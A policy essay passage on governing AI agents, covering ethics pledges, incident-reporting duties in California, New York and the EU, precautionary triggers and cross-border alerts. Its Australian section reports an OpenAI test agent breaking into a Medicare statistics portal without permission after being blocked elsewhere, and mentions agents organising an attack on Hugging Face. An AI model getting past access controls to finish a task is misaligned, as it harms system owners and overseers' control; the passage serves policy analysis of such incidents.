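Staff action has produced one of the clearest successes. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work helping the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. According to press reports, an executive told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the backlash led to the decision. But other companies continued the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

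Buyers can make demands through procurement terms. Since 2001, US law has required federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use, and suppliers now routinely publish reports on their products' accessibility. A university or hospital can set its own terms without such a law. For example, it could buy agents only from suppliers that test them alongside other companies' agents.

Ethicists can have wider influence through standards committees, though it takes longer. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Internet Engineering Task Force declared mass surveillance an attack that its protocols should resist where possible. Encryption then became much more common, though large internet companies also wanted it. Employers pay many committee members to take part, so an ethicist may need years of funding to have a comparable say.

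Ethics review works best when the reviewers can withhold something. From 2020, researchers who wanted grants from Stanford University's AI institute had to explain how they would reduce risks to society, and they received the money only after completing the review. In a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, though this figure relies on the researchers' own reports. A panel that considers projects one at a time can also miss harm that arises when several projects interact.

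Anyone, including ethicists, can respond to a public consultation such as the FSB's recent one on agentic AI in finance. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the June draft suggested adapting staff controls for agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". There is a good ethical objection to this phrase. An employee can understand a rule and take the blame for breaking it, so the comparison might encourage managers to blame the software. In July GFMA (2026), a trade body for banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight instead, and the phrase had been removed by October.

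The sequence fits the idea that GFMA persuaded the FSB but does not prove it. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 respondents, and others may have raised the same point. According to CNA, the FSB attributed its stronger advice on agents to feedback, growing interest from firms and the distinct risks of agents. The new wording, that agents do not reason like humans, suggests that the FSB came to see the comparison as misleading, but does not show who convinced it. Most respondents were companies and trade bodies. Only 17 were individuals, and a few were public-interest groups, such as Finance Watch and Better Markets, so an ethicist's response would have stood out. However, the practices are not binding, and the deletion did not force any firm to change anything.

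### A dropped pledge and an open letter

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew this unilateral pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition suggests that competition was a major reason for the withdrawal, but outsiders cannot tell how much other considerations mattered.

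A reasonable defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. The same reasoning would justify sending all hundred fishing boats after the whales, so it is a better argument for a common rule than for abandoning restraint. It also shows the weakness of the original pledge, which the company could cancel once keeping it became expensive.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls for such pacing on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by late September Davenport wrote that these calls had become "a loud chorus". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry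 and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

The similar titles suggest that the letter at least influenced the language of the debate. But the attack on Hugging Face became public in the same month and could have led to the same promises without the letter. Outside evaluators may also make AI safer without slowing it down. An earlier open letter, in March 2023, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer announced one.

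### Ethics as publicity

Critics suspect that companies use ethics to improve their image and avoid regulation. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI could become "performative restraint". In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of a European Commission expert group, similarly called the group's guidelines "ethics washing". He had helped draw up a list of AI uses that Europe should never allow, including state scoring of citizens, but the final guidelines did not call them non-negotiable.

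Yet the EU's AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring. Nobody has shown that Metzinger's list led to the ban, but lawmakers can still draw on ethical arguments that have no legal force. The charge that ethics work serves as publicity is more convincing when a company sets its own limits, judges whether it has kept them and loses nothing by dropping them.

Ethicists who work for AI companies, such as Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, may be able to raise concerns before a product exists, which outside critics usually cannot. In 2024, TIME's article *Iason Gabriel* predicted that his 274-page paper on agents would influence the company's designs and rules. But the public has little way of knowing how often Google DeepMind takes his advice. The company could publish the advice it rejects, with reasons.

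Before endorsing a pledge, an ethicist can ask who outside the company will check it and what the company loses by breaking it. For example, a contract could let customers leave with a refund if a supplier drops a safety commitment. Companies can also make pledges that take effect only once enough rivals have signed, so that no company has to stop alone. The fishing captains could agree to turn back once 95 of the hundred had promised to. AI companies might need approval from competition authorities for such an agreement, because rivals that jointly slow their work can also harm customers.

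## Reporting incidents and revising the rules

Some rules for agent networks will turn out to be wrong, because their authors cannot foresee how agents and deployers will respond. A regulator can correct them only if it hears about failures, including those that happened to do no harm.

Airlines and their regulators learned from a crash that they needed to share reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within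 ten days usually escapes a penalty.

### Joining separate reports

For agent networks, an incident could be any event in which interacting agents cause harm or enter systems without permission. A near miss is an event that luck or a safeguard stopped from becoming an incident. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 was a near miss. Slow harms such as rising petrol margins involve no single event, so a reporting form also needs a place to record lasting, unexplained changes.

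Suppose a faulty update to a tool in a public directory makes the purchasing agents of 40 small firms order some goods twice. Each firm loses about £2,000 and assumes that its own agent was at fault. A central body might recognise the common cause once it has three reports. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the body has a 32% chance of receiving at least three reports. If each firm has a 10% chance, that rises to 78%. A five-minute form may therefore be more useful than a thorough one that few firms complete.

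The body also has to recognise that the three reports are related. Each should give the time, the agents' identifiers, the model and its version, the tools in use and the shared environment, so that software can search for matches. The body can leave the firms' names out of what it publishes.

People other than the agents' operators should also be able to report incidents. When three firms' agents cut the power to an industrial estate, every agent kept within its limits, so each firm might have thought it had no incident to report. The fish wholesaler that lost power would have known at once. Platforms should report too, because they can see both sides of an exchange.

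Regulators can be overwhelmed if they require too many reports. British firms filed about 900,000 reports of suspected money laundering in 2021–22, partly because it is a crime to fail to report but not to report too readily. AI agents could file reports far faster. It would make sense to require reports only for unauthorised access or harm above a set level, and to make reporting near misses voluntary.

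The first notice can be short because its purpose is to help others stop the damage. It could be due within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion of an incident and cover which agents are involved, what they are doing and how to block them. An explanation of the cause could follow later.

For serious cases, an independent investigator should be able to demand logs from every organisation involved. A public body should set the scope of its own investigation, unlike the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, whose scope OpenAI helped to set. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model because claimants cannot use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. People can then speak more openly to investigators, while courts can still obtain the underlying records by other means. The investigator could publish a technical warning as soon as a fix exists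 and its full findings later.

### Duties in California, New York and the EU

Current laws fall short of this. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Usual deadline |
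|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Catastrophic harm, certain deaths and injuries, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | The same developers | The same events | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| EU, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases |
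| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developers that follow the voluntary code | Similar harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident involving a frontier model". The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition.

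Most of the collective failures described so far would fall outside it. Ten thousand small losses in different places are not a single incident, even if they have a common cause. The German pricing programs were not frontier models and committed no crime. Both laws also exclude falls in share value, so share losses in a repeat of the May 2010 crash would not count towards the $1 billion.

Even when an event qualifies, the developer may not know about it. If two deployers' agents harm each other's customers, the deployers hold most of the evidence, but neither state requires them to report. Members of the public can send reports in both states. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. That is fair to a developer with a good defence, but after a collective failure every developer involved could argue the same.

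The two states differ more in when the reporting period starts. In California, it starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it has finished investigating. Both states require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

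California and New York share little incident information with outsiders. The reports are confidential, though officials may pass them to other agencies, and the public gets an anonymized summary once a year. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later. Annual summaries are too slow for a deployer that needs to know which tool to disconnect.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one of its aims. But in the draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that the Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, so companies can leave near misses unreported. One way for an infringement to count as "widespread" is for the same operator to commit it in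 at least three member states. Three operators that each did the same thing in one country would not meet that test.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. They want it to cover interactions and cumulative harm, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report. They are convincing about the missing reporting route. It is less clear that the draft assumes a single system and occurrence, because its definition, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, includes events that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". A company could read this as covering its agent's part in a chain of events, but may not realise there was a chain if it sees only its own part.

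The code for general-purpose models is more practical about timing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. This helps a company connect its own cases, but someone else has to connect cases across companies.

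Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. But regulators do not have to wait for reports. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Eighty-eight days in Australia

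On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

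The portal stayed online for another 88 days. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record the breach, which it had done by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, and the agency took another five days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. OpenAI attributed its delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

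The damage was minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, on an outdated system separate from Medicare's main one. But anyone else who found the flaw could have used it throughout those 88 days. OpenAI also missed a warning, since the breach happened 19 days before its agents began organising the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, agents got around a barrier to finish a task. If the company had noticed the breach within a few days, it would have had another reason to turn on its monitors for the July tests.

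Neither state law would clearly have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the agent evaded a government website's controls, not OpenAI's. If they had applied, counting from 12 August, New York's deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and California's by 14. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both deadlines start at discovery and so give a company no reason to look for breaches sooner.

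After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI started a review of billions of past agent runs and found the breach. A regulator could instead require developers to check, within a week of a test, the records of any agent with internet access. The check would at least include an automated search for refused requests followed by successful ones.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying unacceptable. Security researchers often use such inboxes, but a company that knows its own agent broke into a government system should also phone someone there. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. A minister's adviser then suggested telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised".

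Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it is sensible, but the company and the agency may both prefer to keep it secret even after that. A law could set a deadline for publication, such as 90 days after the first notice, and let an independent body extend it.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

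The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

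Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to AI under deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. They make three recommendations:

- On timing, regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. The case for a strong measure can weaken as evidence accumulates, just as closing borders does little once a disease has spread.
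- The structure of regulation should let authorities revise rules as they learn more, while keeping the same broad aims.
- Thresholds for action should allow for incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests, where harm could spread quickly through connected systems.

The argument about thresholds depends on how costs grow. Suppose a suspected fault in purchasing agents would, if real, cause £10,000 of damage in its first week, with the weekly damage doubling after that. A precaution costing £50,000 a week would prevent the damage, and a study would show whether the fault is real. Over a six-week study, waiting would cost £630,000 if the fault is real, while the precaution would cost £300,000 either way. Acting at once is therefore worthwhile if the fault is more than 48% likely to be real. Over a ten-week study, waiting would cost £10.23 million and the precaution £500,000,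 so a 5% chance is enough.

If the damage stayed at £10,000 a week, the precaution would never pay for itself. Kolt and colleagues therefore support precaution mainly for harms that can spread and multiply. This approach is hard to apply in practice because regulators have to judge how fast a harm will spread before they have seen much of it.

Kolt and colleagues compared four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU and found that all of them could be revised, but none specified what information would trigger a revision. They see advantages in leaving this open, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. But they observe that regulators often postpone decisions until they have enough evidence, and an official with complete discretion can always ask for another study. One solution is to specify in advance what triggers a temporary measure, and to use a review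 to decide what happens to it afterwards.

### One trigger, worked through

Suppose a banking regulator fears that savings agents running on the same model will all move their customers' money out of one bank on the same day. Its indicator is the share of a bank's deposits that agents on any one model can move without asking the customer. Banks calculate this share every month, and an auditor checks a sample.

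Joint tests suggest that a bank would struggle to pay out more than 25% of its deposits in a day. The trigger has to be lower than that, because the share keeps rising while everyone prepares. If it can rise by three percentage points a month, and measuring it takes one month and installing the safeguard two, the highest safe trigger is

25 − 3 × 3 = 16%

Once a bank reaches 16%, the rules automatically require it to delay large transfers ordered by these agents for a random time of up to five days, unless the customer confirms them personally. If agents tried to move £10 billion out of the bank in one afternoon, about £2 billion would leave each day. A customer moving £10,000 to an account that pays one percentage point more would lose at most £1.37 in interest because of the delay.

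The regulator must publish a review within six months. For the review, it compares withdrawals before and after the duty began, counts complaints and repeats the joint tests. It then keeps, changes or ends the duty. The duty expires after a year unless it is renewed. It also ends if the share stays below 12% for three months. The gap between 12% and 16% keeps the duty from switching on and off with every small change in the share.

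The delay would give the bank and the regulator a few days to respond when agents, rather than their owners, have decided to move money out of the bank. It would not stop an ordinary bank run, because frightened customers could confirm their transfers themselves.

### Expiry dates and fair comparisons

An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a rule, but they may not examine it closely. In 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Renewal should therefore depend on published evidence. Temporary exemptions need expiry dates as much as temporary duties do, because firms exempted for being young may otherwise keep the exemption once they are established.

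Good evidence usually requires a comparison. In 2005 the SEC lifted restrictions on short selling for about a third of the shares in a broad index and kept them for the rest. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.) The restrictions appeared to achieve little, so the SEC abolished them in 2007. After the financial crisis it introduced a new restriction that applies only once a share has fallen by 10% in a day. The comparison was a good one, but it could not show what the restrictions would do in a panic because it took place in a calm market.

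A regulator could introduce a rule for agents in a similar way, starting with six marketplaces chosen at random from twelve. If the rule had no effect, the chance that all six would have fewer incidents than any of the others would be 1 in 924. With three marketplaces chosen from six, the chance of the equivalent result would be 1 in 20, which is much weaker evidence.

The regulator should assign whole marketplaces to the rule, not individual agents, because agents in the same market affect each other. Even then, deployers might move their worst agents to marketplaces without the rule, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. Introducing a rule in stages also leaves some people unprotected for a time, so it is a poor choice for rules against grave harm.

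### Objections to rules that change

Investors may avoid a market if they cannot tell what the rules will be. Spain promised high prices to companies that built solar power plants, then cut payments to existing plants from 2010, and dozens of investors brought claims against it. A trigger fixed in advance is less disruptive, because an agent company can see the limit approaching. The company still cannot know the date, since the share also depends on its rivals' sales, so a minimum notice period would help. Some of the lost investment may also be investment that regulators wanted to deter, because it would have put even more savings agents on the same model.

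Firms also have more time and money than most people to spend on influencing revisions. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the act that covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That was close to a duty to report near misses, and the current law contains nothing as broad. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened developers' duties in the final act, but does not say which company or argument changed which clause.

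The power to choose what a review covers also matters. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. It has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the gap for collective failures lies. New York's system is more flexible, because its AI office can recommend any change to the law in its yearly report and can consider adding its own reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. A regulator can reduce firms' influence by publishing who asked for each change and by paying for independent experts to take part.

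Firms and agents will also adapt to whatever a regulator measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. In the savings example, a company could present two nearly identical versions of a model as separate models, or have customers approve every future transfer with one click. A bank could hold its share at 15.9%. The regulator can respond by testing how agents behave as well as checking their labels, for instance by showing all the agents the same simulated rate cut and counting how many leave together. It should also expect to replace the indicator eventually, which it can do during the reviews.

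Revision can also loosen rules. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and support measures, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

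There is a reasonable case for the delay, because companies would have struggled to comply without standards. But the Omnibus began to apply on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from it. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because systems already in service when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for sensitive uses that enter service during the extra 16 months could therefore stay exempt. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

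The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

### Alerts across borders

Agents can cause harm in a country whose authorities have no power over the people running them. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted an early warning convention that requires countries to notify those that an accident may affect. Hugging Face, like Sweden, detected the problem before anyone at its source had warned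 it. But a government usually knows where its reactors are, and it may not know that a company's agents have broken into something abroad. An international alert for agents therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

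Such a channel could be most useful when agents from one country attack systems in the other without anyone ordering it. A government that received a prompt warning, with instructions for blocking the agents, would be less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. However, it might not believe the warning, since a state that had ordered the attack could also claim it was an accident. Sharing the agents' identifiers and some of their logs would make the claim easier to check, but could reveal how a company's systems work.

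A channel between two governments would not have helped Services Australia, so countries also need a wider network of contacts who answer at any hour. They need a common scale of severity and an agreement that the first message about an incident need not explain its cause. They should test the network regularly with invented incidents, including one in the early hours of the morning.
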